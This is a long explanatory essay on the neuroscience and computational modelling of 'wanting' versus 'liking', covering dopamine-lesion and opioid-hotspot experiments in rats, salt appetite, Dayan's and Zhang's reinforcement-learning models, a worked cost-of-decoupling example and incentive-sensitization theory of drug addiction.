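# Changing what an agent wants and what it enjoys, together or apart, and which changes a self-modifying agent should accept

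## Wanting and liking, and the evidence that they are separate

Wanting and liking are two parts of what psychologists call reward. Wanting is the pull that draws a person or an animal towards something, and liking is the pleasure of having it. They usually go together. A minor exception is when someone watching a film keeps eating peanuts they no longer much enjoy.

Since the late 1980s, neuroscientists have gathered evidence, mostly from rats, that wanting and liking depend on partly different brain systems, so that a lesion, electrical stimulation or a drug can change one and leave the other nearly unchanged. Philosophers ask which changes in their own desires people have reason to accept, and computer scientists ask a similar question about artificial agents that can rewrite their own goals. The distinction matters to both questions because a change in what an agent pursues need not change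 what it enjoys.

### The terms

Wanting, technically called incentive salience, is the motivational pull of an object or of a cue for it, such as the rustle of a peanut packet. It shows in pursuit, effort and captured attention. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, describe it as the process that turns "cold" information about a thing into an attraction that an animal will work for. Liking is the pleasure an object gives when one has it.

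Reward learning is the forming of associations and predictions, such as learning that rustling means peanuts and that reaching gets them. A prediction doesn't have to motivate the person who makes it, since someone can know exactly when the canteen opens and not care.

A considered desire rests on a judgement of what would be good or useful. The film-watcher may judge that she should save her appetite for dinner, and so desire to stop eating, even as she reaches for more peanuts. Endorsement is an agent's approval, on reflection, of having a given desire, rather than of the thing desired. A man can desire a promotion because he judges it useful and still wish he cared less about promotions. Another man feels a strong pull towards his evening run and is glad that he does.

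The everyday word "want" covers both a pull toward something and a considered desire for it. In the laboratory sense, wanting is only the pull. *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) separates the pull from considered desire because the pull needs no elaborate expectation about the outcome and depends more on structures below the cortex. One of its examples is a crack cocaine user who scrabbles on the floor for white granules that he knows are not cocaine. Neither a false belief nor a considered desire for the granules explains why he does this. The pull can also work without the person noticing it, whereas "want" in everyday use usually implies awareness.

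### How researchers measure them, and what the measures miss

The standard method for measuring liking in animals is the taste reactivity test. An experimenter runs a little sugar water or bitter quinine through a tube into a rat's mouth, films the rat's face and paws, and counts movements in slow motion. Rats respond to sweetness with rhythmic tongue protrusions and paw licks, and to bitterness with gapes and headshakes. Apes, monkeys, and human babies on the day they are born make related faces. Because the rat does nothing to get the taste, the count does not depend on whether it would have sought the taste out. However, the test covers only tastes and does not directly measure what the rat feels.

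Researchers have traditionally measured reward by effort, choice and intake (how hard a rat presses a lever, which food it picks and how much it eats). These measure wanting. Berridge and Robinson point out that researchers long inferred liking from them too, because they assumed that animals want things exactly as much as they like them. Under that assumption, nobody could observe a difference between the two. Effort can also mislead about wanting, since a rat with poor coordination will press less however much it wants the reward.

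How animals approach cues helps researchers separate wanting from learning. When a lever slides into the cage just before food arrives, some rats run to the lever and sniff, nibble and bite it, while others run to the food tray. The lever predicts food equally well for all of them, so Berridge and colleagues conclude that a cue's predictive value is distinct from its attraction. Recording only visits to the lever would miss the other rats' attraction to the tray. In another test, experimenters present the cue while a rat is working for a reward that no longer comes, and count the burst of extra presses.

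People can give ratings, but ratings have problems too. Two people may rate the same stimulus differently because one has felt more intense pain and so has a wider scale in mind, and people also adjust their answers to fit theories about how they ought to feel (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015, *Pleasure systems in the brain*). Ratings also miss whatever the rater cannot notice. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for salt water and another for a dose of cocaine too small to produce any feeling or any detectable change in heart and circulation. The users said both buttons were worthless, but they kept pressing the cocaine button more.

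### The dopamine experiments

In the 1980s the leading view was that dopamine produces pleasure. Dopamine is a chemical messenger that neurons in the midbrain release into several areas, including the nucleus accumbens and the neostriatum, two neighbouring structures deep in the forebrain. According to Wise's "anhedonia hypothesis", an animal on a dopamine blocker no longer enjoys food, sex or drugs. Wise later gave up the idea.

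Recordings from neurons already fitted this view badly. In trained monkeys, dopamine neurons responded to a light that signaled a tasty liquid but often did not respond when the liquid arrived. But the light may itself have been pleasant because it signaled the liquid. Berridge and Robinson judged that they could not decide between the hypotheses from recordings alone, so they turned to lesions.

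The experimenters injected 28 rats with a toxin that destroys dopamine neurons and ten with a harmless solution. Rats that lose enough dopamine stop eating and drinking and will starve even with food in front of them, so the experimenters fed them by tube. Of the rats given the toxin, the analysis covers only the twelve that still ate nothing when the tests ended 17 days after surgery. These rats showed as many pleasure reactions to sugar water in the mouth as the control rats did. Both groups showed more pleasure reactions to a stronger sugar solution, and they showed the same disgust at quinine.

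The amount of dopamine the rats had lost matters because a small remainder might be enough for pleasure. The twelve rats had lost an average of 90% in the neostriatum and 74% in the accumbens. Robinson and Berridge later gave the loss as 98–99% in both structures, but that figure holds for only some of the animals. Eight had lost more than 98% in the neostriatum but an average of 85% in the accumbens, and only three had lost more than 99% in both. The eight made more pleasure reactions to sugar than the controls did, an average of 5.9 against 3.3, whereas the pleasure hypothesis predicts fewer. The three most depleted rats still made pleasure reactions, but no more than the controls did.

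Three rats are weak evidence that the pleasure of sweetness needs no dopamine at all. There is much better evidence that a dopamine loss large enough to abolish eating leaves the reaction to sweetness intact, which is all that the separation of wanting from liking requires. The experimenters dropped every rat that began to eat again, so the remaining rats were selected for lacking appetite, and the finding was that they still liked sweetness.

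Berridge and Robinson conclude that the rats failed to eat even though they could make the movements of eating. Dopamine loss does impair movement, but these rats licked and made normal mouth movements when a taste reached their tongues. In other studies, rats with similar lesions groomed themselves as much as healthy rats or more.

Stimulation gives the reverse pattern. Rats with an electrode in the lateral hypothalamus eat avidly while the current is on, yet Berridge and Valenstein found that the current did not increase their pleasure reactions to sweet tastes. If anything it increased disgust. The current excites many systems besides dopamine, so a drug placed in the accumbens makes a more precise test. There amphetamine, which raises dopamine, magnified the bursts of work that a sugar cue set off, and only while the cue was present. It did not raise pleasure reactions to sugar, as Berridge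 and colleagues report. (Opioid drugs at certain sites raise both.)

Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, and some patients become apathetic. According to Robinson and Berridge, studies of such patients found that they gave normal liking ratings to sugar and to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes, even when they were apathetic towards these and other rewards. These ratings complement the evidence from rats, whose liking has to be judged from their facial expressions because they can't report it.

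### The dispute over dopamine and pleasure

Drug trials in healthy people give less clear results. The closest human version of the rat test is by Korb, Götzendorfer and colleagues (2020), in *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption*. They gave 131 volunteers a dopamine blocker, an opioid blocker or a placebo, and had them squeeze a handgrip to earn chocolate milk or gentle strokes on the forearm. Electrodes recorded activity in the muscles used to smile and frown. Both drugs reduced effort for the milk. On a scale set by each person's strongest squeeze, average effort was 75 with the dopamine blocker, 74 with the opioid blocker and 80 with the placebo. Neither drug reduced effort for the strokes.

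During consumption, people on placebo smiled more at rewards they liked more. This relation was somewhat weaker on the dopamine blocker and reversed on the opioid blocker, which is roughly what the rat work predicts. The difference between the drugs narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.09), though a Bayesian analysis supported it. Neither drug changed people's ratings of wanting or liking.

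Soutschek, Weber and colleagues (2021) used the same two blockers in *Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity* and got a different result. Their 116 volunteers rated how much they wanted and how much they liked everyday items such as candles and batteries. The opioid blocker lowered wanting from 4.9 to 4.5 on a ten-point scale and left liking at 5.2. The dopamine blocker had no reliable effect on either. So it is not simply the case that, in people, dopamine controls wanting and opioids control liking.

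The two trials do less damage to the claim that wanting and liking are separate. Neither found that blocking dopamine reduced liking, and Soutschek and colleagues note two earlier studies in which dopamine drugs changed how hard people worked but not how much they said they wanted the reward. When someone is asked how much she wants a packet of batteries, she probably reports a considered desire more than a pull toward them.

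The result that fits worst comes from a study of music. In *Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music*, Ferreri, Mas-Herrero and colleagues (2019) had 27 healthy people listen to music in three sessions, each after a different pill: levodopa, which the brain converts to dopamine; risperidone, which blocks dopamine receptors; and a placebo. Levodopa raised both the pleasure of the music and the motivation connected with it, and risperidone lowered both. Drowsiness might explain the drop under risperidone but not the rise under levodopa. Ferreri and colleagues conclude that dopamine has a causal role in musical pleasure and may work differently in abstract pleasures than in food.

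The trial's result could have come about even if wanting and liking are separate. Pursuing a reward and having it are hard to tell apart in music, because a listener spends most of a song waiting for what comes next, so a drug that strengthens anticipation could also raise reported enjoyment. Risperidone also blocks serotonin receptors, so its effect may not be due to dopamine alone. But the trial gives no evidence that either explanation is correct. With 27 listeners and one kind of reward, it does not overturn the findings on taste, but it is a good reason not to generalize them to other pleasures. Dopamine looks unnecessary for the pleasure of sweetness, but it may well contribute to pleasures that depend on expectation.

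Drugs such as cocaine and amphetamine raise a similar difficulty, because they act on dopamine and produce euphoria. Berridge and Robinson list this among the possible problems for their view. The older view also still has supporters. Robinson and Berridge complain that Volkow and colleagues, prominent addiction researchers, were still tying reduced dopamine release to reduced euphoria in 2016.

Another doubt is whether the rats' facial expressions show pleasure. The basic circuits for these expressions are in the brainstem, and rats still make them when the forebrain is disconnected from it, so the dopamine-depleted rats may have been showing a reflex without enjoying anything. Berridge and Robinson ran a second experiment to address this objection. They gave depleted rats a new sweet taste three times, each time followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. The rats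 learned to gape at the taste just as the controls did, and rats with a disconnected forebrain cannot learn this. In a third experiment, the sedative diazepam, which makes food more palatable to rats, increased pleasure reactions in the depleted rats as it did in the controls. Berridge and colleagues also found that rats with intact brains that were short of sodium came to like a solution three times as salty as seawater about as much as they liked sugar. A fixed reflex to the chemistry of a taste would not change in these ways.

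That answers the worry about reflexes but not the one about feeling. Berridge and Robinson define liking as a core process that usually produces conscious pleasure but can occur without it. Anyone who thinks only felt pleasure matters will therefore put more weight on the patients' ratings than on the rat experiments.

Finally, it is unclear how far findings about taste apply to other pleasures. Berridge and Kringelbach argue that they apply to many, because brain scans show heavily overlapping activity during food, sex, drugs and music, though they grant that scans show correlation and not cause. The music trial suggests that the overlap is incomplete, as does the finding by Korb and colleagues that their drugs reduced participants' effort to get milk but not to be stroked.

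### Why an animal might have both

If wanting is what moves an animal, it is not obvious what liking is for. In *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, the computational neuroscientist Peter Dayan (2022) proposes that liking is a quick first guess at a value that the animal can establish only later. In his account, survival depends on the nourishment in food, which digestion takes a long time to reveal. By then the animal has done many other things, and it is hard to tell which of its actions led to the nourishment. Taste provides an estimate at once. Sweetness usually means calories, so the estimate is usually good, but later information must be able to cancel it.

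The idea has an exact form in reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from rewards. The agent keeps an estimate V of how much reward will follow from each situation, and at every step it corrects V by a fraction of a prediction error, δ:

δ = r + [φ(next) − φ(now)] + V(next) − V(now)

Here r is the true worth received at this step, such as nutrients reaching the gut, and φ is a guess at a situation's worth based on taste. Dayan identifies the bracketed term with liking. Without that term, this is a standard learning rule, and there is good evidence that some dopamine neurons signal that rule's δ.

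Suppose an animal tastes something sweet and φ jumps from 0 to 1. The error δ is immediately positive, so whatever the animal just did gets credit before the food is digested. When digestion is over, φ drops back to 0, which subtracts 1. If nutrients worth 1 arrive at that moment, they cancel the subtraction and nothing needs correcting. If none arrive, the subtraction remains, and over repeated meals it spreads back to earlier predictions and lowers the estimate. φ, which Dayan compares to a loan, later takes away whatever it adds, so it speeds up learning without changing where the estimates finally settle.

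Dayan illustrates this with a simulation of three flavours. The first is nourishing but not sweet (φ = 0, r = 2), the second is very sweet but not nourishing (φ = 2, r = 0), and the third is moderate in both (φ = 1, r = 1). The very sweet flavour becomes attractive fastest, but its value then falls to zero. The nourishing one gains value slowly and ends highest. The moderate one reaches its proper value quickly and stays there. As far as Dayan knew, nobody had tested this on animals, so these results are predictions. In related experiments, an animal licks one substance while a tube delivers another to its stomach. These experiments suggest that signals from the gut govern long-run consumption more than taste does.

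On this account, when liking and wanting disagree about a food, wanting is normally the better guide to whether the food is good for us, though many people would expect the reverse. This is because wanting has had time to adjust to the food's real effects. But wanting is the better guide only while the late signal is accurate. If a drug adds to δ directly, no term in the formula later subtracts that amount.

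The account has gaps, several of which Dayan points out. The guess ought to last until the gut has finished, but it is unclear whether pleasure signals can last that long. Animals that eat nourishing and empty pellets less than two minutes apart easily confuse which one nourished them. Fructose can taste sweeter than glucose and is useful to the liver, yet it apparently produces little signal from the gut. Some procedures make animals strongly want things they still dislike.

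Liking also changes with experience, but the simulations hold φ fixed. An animal that falls ill after a meal comes to find the food disgusting, even when the food was not the cause. An occasional change like this does not affect the formula's final estimates, but a real animal may avoid the food from then on and so never eat enough of it to learn that it was harmless.

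## Changes that move wanting and liking together, and changes that part them

A change in how an agent responds to an object can raise, lower or leave unchanged how much the agent wants the object, and likewise how much it likes the object. Excluding the case where neither changes, there are eight kinds of change. A change is coupled if wanting and liking move in the same direction by similar amounts, and decoupled otherwise. A decoupled change is one-sided if only one of the two moves.

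The table gives an example of each. Most of the examples come from *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* (Castro, Cole and Berridge, 2015), a review of experiments on rats. The review repeatedly refers to two brain structures: the nucleus accumbens, whose outer part is called the shell, and the ventral pallidum, which receives signals from the accumbens.

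| Wanting | Liking | Kind | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Coupled | An opioid drug near the front of the accumbens shell makes rats eat more and enjoy sugar more |
| Down | Down | Coupled | The same drug in the front half of the ventral pallidum reduces both |
| Up | Down | Decoupled | The same drug at the back of the accumbens shell makes rats eat more but enjoy sugar less |
| Down | Up | Decoupled | Rats that have stopped eating after losing their dopamine receive diazepam, which makes tastes more pleasant |
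| Up | Same | One-sided | Amphetamine in the accumbens makes rats work harder when a sugar cue appears |
| Down | Same | One-sided | Rats that lose their dopamine stop eating but still enjoy sweetness |
| Same | Up | One-sided | Rats with damage to the central amygdala come to enjoy strong salt when short of sodium, but do not seek it or drink it |
| Same | Down | One-sided | Nausea has put a rat off sugar, but it goes on pressing a lever for sugar until it tastes some again |
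| Up a lot | Up a little | Decoupled | An invented case: hunger makes a stale bun slightly nicer and very hard to pass by |

Lower wanting with higher liking is the hardest combination to find. No single treatment in the review by Castro and colleagues clearly produces it, so the example in the table combines two treatments. Dopamine loss alone came close to producing it in some rats, but not in those that had lost the most dopamine.

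A figure in *Building a neuroscience of pleasure and well-being* uses a simpler scheme with three patterns: wanting and liking in balance, both declining, and wanting rising while liking declines, which it links to addiction. The scheme covers some important disorders, but it omits a rise in liking and the case of a rat that enjoys sugar but will not eat.

A change in which wanting and liking both rise but wanting rises faster is harder to classify, because the two have no common unit. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, suggest that bodily needs may cause such a change, raising the pull of a cue more than the pleasure of the reward. Researchers measure wanting in lever presses or millilitres drunk and liking in tongue protrusions. In one experiment on rats short of sodium, pleasure reactions to very salty water rose 40-fold, while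 the amount of a weaker salt solution they drank rose about eightfold. Because the pleasure reactions had started close to zero, we can't conclude that liking rose five times as much as wanting. A more useful test is whether the change leads the agent to choose something it likes less, which requires no common unit.

Changes also differ in how many objects they affect. Sodium shortage makes salt attractive without changing how attractive sugar is, whereas dopamine loss weakens the desire for both food and water. A general change may affect an agent's choices less than a specific one. Zhang and colleagues note that in standard reinforcement learning, multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change the best course of action. Someone whose desires all doubled in strength would still rank them in the same order. But getting things takes just as much effort when desires weaken,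 so an agent whose desires all become weak enough may do nothing.

Finally, changes differ in how long they last. Amphetamine raises a rat's wanting for sugar but not its liking, and the effect ends when the drug wears off. Repeated large doses can raise wanting alone for weeks. In an experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe, the brain's response to a sugar cue was still stronger a month later.

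### Hunger and the need for salt

Hunger makes food more attractive and also makes it taste better. The second effect, called alliesthesia, also occurs with other needs. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes how water is more pleasant when we are thirsty, warmth when we are cold and coolness when we are hot. Hungry rats make more pleasure reactions to sugar than full ones, but not if their forebrain has been disconnected. In the 1980s the psychologist Frederick Toates proposed that bodily needs act on cues in a similar way, so that the smell of baking attracts a hungry person strongly but someone who has just had lunch only weakly.

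Orexin, a peptide made only in the hypothalamus and associated with hunger and arousal, may help explain why hunger affects both wanting and liking. When Ho and Berridge injected it into the back of the ventral pallidum, rats made more pleasure reactions to sugar and no fewer disgust reactions to quinine. Injections into the nearby hypothalamus changed neither reaction. So the lateral hypothalamus, where electrical stimulation raises eating but not liking, also produces a chemical that can raise liking when it acts in the ventral pallidum. These injections don't show whether it does so in ordinary hunger.

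In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) used salt because laboratory rats have never been short of sodium, so they cannot have learned what salt is like when they are short of it. (This is Mike Robinson, not the Terry Robinson of the dopamine experiments.) Twelve rats learned that when one metal lever slid into the cage, they would get a squirt of water three times as salty as the sea through a tube in the mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

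The experimenters then injected drugs that imitate the body's signals of sodium shortage. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever and the third lever did not change.

The rats tasted the salt again only afterwards. They now made 40 times as many pleasure reactions to it as before, and less than half as many disgust reactions. Wanting and liking had both risen, but the rats had wanted the lever before they could find out that they now enjoyed salt. Sodium shortage changed both without the sequence people usually suppose, in which we try a thing, enjoy it and then pursue it. More than 80% of the rats also showed pleasure reactions to the lever itself, before any salt arrived.

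The change was also temporary. Five days after the test, when their sodium levels were back to normal, the rats were much less attracted to the lever, although they had not tasted the strong solution in between.

It is unclear how far this extends. Robinson and Berridge concede that learning to approach the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to find another lever attractive. They also cite earlier experiments in which rats newly short of sodium did not act to get salt until they had tasted it in that state. In other studies, rats did press a lever for salt at once when the lever was distinctively associated with it. The need for salt thus seems to change how attractive a cue is faster than it changes what a rat expects from its own actions.

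A complete reversal may also be unique to salt. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports recordings from dopamine neurons in rats as they tasted a salty solution. When the rats' sodium levels were normal, the taste suppressed licking and lowered the neurons' activity below baseline. After sodium depletion, the rats licked vigorously and the neurons responded more strongly than they had to sugar. The researchers knew of no other food that can either punish or reward an animal depending on the state of its body. Hunger usually makes an already attractive food more attractive and rarely has to overcome disgust.

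### Opioid sites in the brain

A drug can raise wanting and liking together without any bodily need, but at other injection sites the same drug can raise wanting while leaving liking unchanged or reducing it. Castro and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers injected DAMGO, which activates mu opioid receptors, at many points in the inner part of the accumbens shell. At every point, it made rats eat two to eight times their usual amount. It also tripled their pleasure reactions to sugar, but only in a patch of about one cubic millimetre towards the front and top. At the back it reduced those reactions, and elsewhere it left them unchanged.

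Researchers call a site like the front patch a hedonic hotspot, and a site where the drug reduces pleasure reactions a coldspot. The ventral pallidum has the opposite layout. DAMGO increased both eating and pleasure reactions in its back half and reduced both in its front half. Another drug, bicuculline, increased eating throughout the ventral pallidum without changing the facial reactions.

Drugs that act on two other types of opioid receptor had a similar pattern of effects in the accumbens, increasing pleasure in the front hotspot and decreasing it at the back. One of these drugs increased pleasure reactions in the hotspot but didn't consistently increase eating, whether it acted there or elsewhere in the inner shell. This is better evidence than the amygdala damage that liking can increase without wanting, because it doesn't depend on a brain injury.

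Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, report another hedonic hotspot. The olfactory tubercle is continuous with the accumbens and receives signals about smell. In 13 rats, they injected its front inner part with DAMGO, orexin or muscimol, a drug that usually quiets neurons, and all three drugs increased pleasure reactions to sugar. In 12 other rats, they injected the front outer part, where none of the drugs increased these reactions and DAMGO slightly reduced them. The rats did not make pleasure reactions before the sugar arrived, so the drugs seem to have amplified an existing pleasure. The tests measured facial reactions but not eating, so they leave open whether the injections also increase wanting.

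Murata and Berridge note that the hotspots lie inside larger circuits that generate wanting. An intervention that reaches a large part of these circuits is therefore likely to affect wanting over a wider area than it affects liking. Berridge and Kringelbach observe that when facial reactions diverge from other measures of eating, the cause is usually a change in wanting.

However, eating more does not always mean wanting more. Muscimol in the accumbens shell makes rats eat more, but in several experiments it did not make them work harder for food or respond more strongly to food cues. In other experiments, it did make them work harder for sugar. Opioid drugs in the same region increase eating and also strengthen the effect of learned cues, so it is more reasonable to describe their effect as increased wanting.

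### Acquired tastes and taste aversions

Learning can also move wanting and liking together, and the change can outlast any bodily need. Pairing a taste with another taste, with calories or with illness changes the facial reactions it produces. Someone who first drinks coffee with plenty of sugar may come to enjoy its bitterness, and then the drink and its smell become more attractive. If wanting and liking have risen by similar amounts, the acquired taste is a coupled change.

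Taste aversions are easier to study, because a single bout of illness can produce one. The rat soon gapes at the sweet taste, as in the lithium chloride experiment, but its pursuit of sugar can take longer to change. Zhang and colleagues quote an account by Dickinson and Balleine of rats that learned to press a lever for sugar water before they acquired an aversion to it. Rats that then had a chance to taste the sugar again showed little interest in the lever, while the others kept pressing as if they did not know about their aversion.

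An aversion can therefore lower liking first and wanting later. The rat's wanting for the sugar doesn't fall until it tastes the sugar again. In the salt experiment, by contrast, the rats' attraction to the cue changed before they had tasted anything.

Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, offer two possible reasons for the difference. One is that an aversion adds a new association to older ones that compete with it, whereas a bodily need may act more directly on the brain's valuation of the cue. The other is that, after long training, a cue may bring to mind only a vague idea of something tasty, which leaves out the particular taste the aversion is tied to. If a bad watermelon has made you ill, for example, the thought of watermelon may put you off, while the thought of something juicy still attracts you.

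Dayan and Berridge apply this second explanation to an experiment by Holland in which rats were trained for a long time before an aversion made their food worthless. The rats put their heads into the food dish less often when the food cue appeared, yet the cue still made them work harder at the response that had earned that food. Vague expectations could explain this, but Dayan and Berridge present the idea as a hypothesis and suggest experiments to test it. Well-practised actions can also persist for other reasons, such as habit.

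### A model of how wanting changes without liking

The model by Zhang and colleagues describes how a cue's pull can change at the moment an animal meets it, before the animal learns anything new. It starts from the learned values of ordinary reinforcement learning and adds a factor κ (kappa), which stands for the present state of the body and of the brain's wanting system. Writing W for wanting, the usual form is:

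W = κ × r + γ × V(next)

Here r is the learned value of the immediate reward, V(next) is the learned value of whatever follows, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. If κ is 1, wanting equals the learned value. Appetite raises κ above 1 and satiety lowers it below 1. Suppose a cue comes just before a biscuit with a learned value of 4, and no reward follows the biscuit. Wanting is 4 when the animal is in the same state as when it learned about the biscuit (κ = 1), 8 when κ is 2, and 2 when κ is one half.

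Multiplication can't explain the salt experiment, because κ is always positive. If salt has a learned value of −2, a κ of 3 makes it −6 and the lever more repellent than before. For reversals the model therefore uses addition:

W = r + log κ + γ × V(next)

When κ is 50, log κ is about 3.9, and adding it raises wanting for the salt lever from −2 to 1.9. Adding the same amount to every value keeps the order of preference. Multiplying by a negative κ would also make a bad thing good, but it would reverse that order. With a κ of −1, three salt solutions worth −1, −2 and −3 would become worth 1, 2 and 3, so the worst would become the best.

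Here r also stands for how much the agent enjoys the reward on receiving it. This is a simplification, because the equations do not model liking separately and r stood for nourishment in Dayan's formula. The agent's wanting and liking for the biscuit both start at 4. Doubling κ is a one-sided change that raises wanting to 8 and leaves liking at 4. If a better recipe doubles r instead, and κ stays at 1, both rise to 8 once the agent has learned about the new biscuit. An observer who recorded only how hard the agent worked for biscuits could not tell the two changes apart.

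A need such as hunger may change both terms. If hunger raises the pleasure of the biscuit from 4 to 6 and κ from 1 to 1.5, then wanting rises from 4 to 9 once the agent has tasted the biscuit while hungry. Wanting has then more than doubled while liking has risen by half, so the model can produce the hard case from two ordinary effects.

An experiment with two successive cues tests the multiplicative form. Rats learned that one tone came first, then another, then sugar. Suppose the sugar is worth 4 and γ is 0.9. No sugar immediately follows the first tone, so κ has nothing to multiply, and the tone's value stays at 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. The second tone comes right before the sugar, so doubling κ raises its value from 4 to 8. When the experimenters gave rats amphetamine, or had sensitized them with repeated doses weeks earlier, neurons in the ventral pallidum responded more to the second tone but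 not to the sugar itself. The change appeared on the first presentations, before the rats could have learned anything new. This supports the model if the rats really do want the second tone more, and they did poke their noses into the sugar dish much more often while it sounded.

In a separate group of rats in the salt experiment, Robinson and Berridge measured a protein that marks recent activity in neurons. In the nucleus accumbens, the protein rose most when a rat was short of sodium and also saw the salt lever, and less when the rat was only short of sodium. This also fits the model's claim that wanting depends on a cue and a bodily state together.

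A system that planned ahead might also work out that salt would now be good, without tasting it. Zhang and colleagues accept this possibility, but point out that rats' extra effort for a reward begins when its cue appears and fades as soon as the cue goes. In one test the cue lasted about 30 seconds, and it would be odd for a planner to conclude that sugar was worth having and abandon that conclusion half a minute later. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* presents a different model, in which bodily needs steer the choice of action, and also applies it to salt appetite. So κ is not the only possible explanation for the salt findings.

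The model's main weakness is that κ has no independent measure in these experiments. Researchers infer a rise in κ from the same change in behaviour or neural firing that the rise is supposed to explain. They also choose between multiplying and adding according to whether the value changed sign. The model also lacks a mechanism for making κ act on the right cues. Zhang and colleagues suppose that each appetite has its own κ, which sometimes affects other appetites, as when some people addicted to cocaine also become hypersexual. They list this as a problem for later models.

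### What decoupling costs

An invented example shows when a gap between wanting and liking matters. An agent has a free hour and can listen to music or scroll through a feed. It always picks the one it wants more. Music scores 6 for both wanting and liking, and scrolling scores 4 for both, so the agent chooses music and gets 6 units of pleasure.

Suppose a coupled change sets both wanting and liking for scrolling to 7. The agent scrolls, and its pleasure is 7. A decoupled change might instead set wanting to 7 and liking to 3. Wanting rises by the same amount in both cases, and the agent still scrolls, but its pleasure falls from 6 to 3.

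The problem can also come from a change to the better option. Suppose the agent's wanting and liking for scrolling both stay at 4, while its wanting for music goes to 3 and its liking for music rises to 8. The agent scrolls because it wants that more, and gets 4 in enjoyment instead of the 8 it would get from music.

The cost of decoupling is the best available liking minus the liking of what the agent chooses:

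cost = highest liking among the options − liking of the most wanted option

| Situation | Music (wanting, liking) | Scrolling (wanting, liking) | Choice | Pleasure | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6, 6 | 4, 4 | Music | 6 | 0 |
| Scrolling rises in both | 6, 6 | 7, 7 | Scrolling | 7 | 0 |
| Scrolling rises in wanting, falls in liking | 6, 6 | 7, 3 | Scrolling | 3 | 3 |
| Music falls in wanting, rises in liking | 3, 8 | 4, 4 | Scrolling | 4 | 4 |
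| Scrolling rises in both, wanting much more | 6, 6 | 9, 5 | Scrolling | 5 | 1 |
| Both options fall in both | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | Music | 2 | 0 |

The calculation compares wanting with wanting and liking with liking, so it needs no exchange rate between them. It also shows when the hard case does harm. With scrolling at 9 for wanting and 5 for liking, the agent gives up something it likes at 6 for something it likes at 5. If its liking for scrolling had risen to 7 instead, the agent would lose nothing, however strongly it wanted to scroll.

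The agent can lose pleasure even when the cost is zero. When both options become dull, as in the last row, the agent still picks the better one but gets only 2. The cost is the pleasure the agent misses by wanting the wrong thing, which can differ from the drop in its pleasure. When wanting for music goes to 3 and liking to 8, the agent's pleasure drops by 2, from 6 to 4, but the cost is 4 because music would now give it 8.

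The measure covers a single choice and includes only pleasure. It leaves out boredom after the fifth song, effort, later consequences and anything the agent judges to be good apart from enjoyment. For example, an agent with an exam tomorrow might have good reason to choose neither option.

Decoupled changes can be harmless or even helpful. If music stays at 6 for both wanting and liking, raising the wanting for scrolling from 4 to 5 and cutting the liking for it to 1 does no harm, because the agent still chooses music. If scrolling starts at 7 for wanting and 3 for liking, a treatment that lowers only the wanting, to 5, makes the agent choose music again and doubles its pleasure from 3 to 6.

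## Drug craving

Drug craving is a strong, consciously felt desire for a drug. It often starts when someone sees a cue, such as a pipe or a familiar bar. In a meta-analysis that Robinson and Berridge cite, a one-unit rise on measures of craving and response to cues was associated with more than double the odds of later drug use or relapse. But people also relapse without strong craving, so the feeling is not the same as wanting in the technical sense.

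In 1993, Robinson and Berridge proposed incentive-sensitization theory, according to which addictive drugs can make a person want the drug more and more without making the person like it more. For much of the twentieth century, researchers had thought that people start taking a drug because they enjoy it and carry on because stopping makes them ill. Robinson and Berridge proposed their theory partly to explain cases that this older explanation does not fit. Nicotine is not strongly pleasurable, cocaine causes only weak withdrawal, and many people relapse months after withdrawal has ended.

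### The argument

The theory combines three premises:

1. Repeated drug use, with gaps between doses, sensitizes the dopamine systems of vulnerable people, so that these systems respond more strongly to the drug and its cues.
2. The change lasts long after drug use stops.
3. These dopamine systems produce wanting but not liking.

If all three are true, a vulnerable person who keeps using a drug will develop stronger wanting that persists after she quits. Her liking for the drug could rise, fall or stay the same. However, the premises alone do not explain why she would come to want the drug in particular rather than want everything more. Robinson and Berridge answer that cues become associated with the drug, and the extra wanting attaches to those cues. It is not entirely confined to them, since sensitized rats also respond more strongly to a cue for sugar.

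The theory is about people with intense urges to take drugs that persist despite terrible consequences and a sincere wish to quit. Most drug users are not like this. Robinson and Berridge report that 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and that under 4% of people whose doctors prescribe opioids for pain develop problematic use. Many who abuse drugs in their late teens or twenties stop on their own by their thirties or forties, perhaps because they never became strongly sensitized. It is reasonable to restrict the theory to people who are strongly sensitized, but the theory would be circular if the only sign of sensitization were difficulty stopping, so researchers need to measure sensitization separately.

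### Whether drugs sensitize people, and for how long

Sensitization, the opposite of tolerance, means that the same dose has a larger effect after repeated use. In the 1980s, researchers found that repeated doses of amphetamine or cocaine made rats increasingly active and released increasing amounts of dopamine. Some rats sensitized far more readily than others, depending on their genes, sex, hormones and earlier stress.

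In the earliest experiments, researchers gave animals the drug, whereas people with addictions take it themselves. Later experiments showed that rats also become sensitized when they dose themselves. Vanderschuren and Pierce objected that the effect was absent in rats that took cocaine for six or more hours a day, which were supposed to be the best model of addiction. Other researchers tested such rats 30 days after the last dose and did find sensitization, which suggests that tolerance had temporarily hidden it. Rats that take cocaine in binges with pauses between them, as people tend to, show the strongest sensitization and work hardest for the drug.

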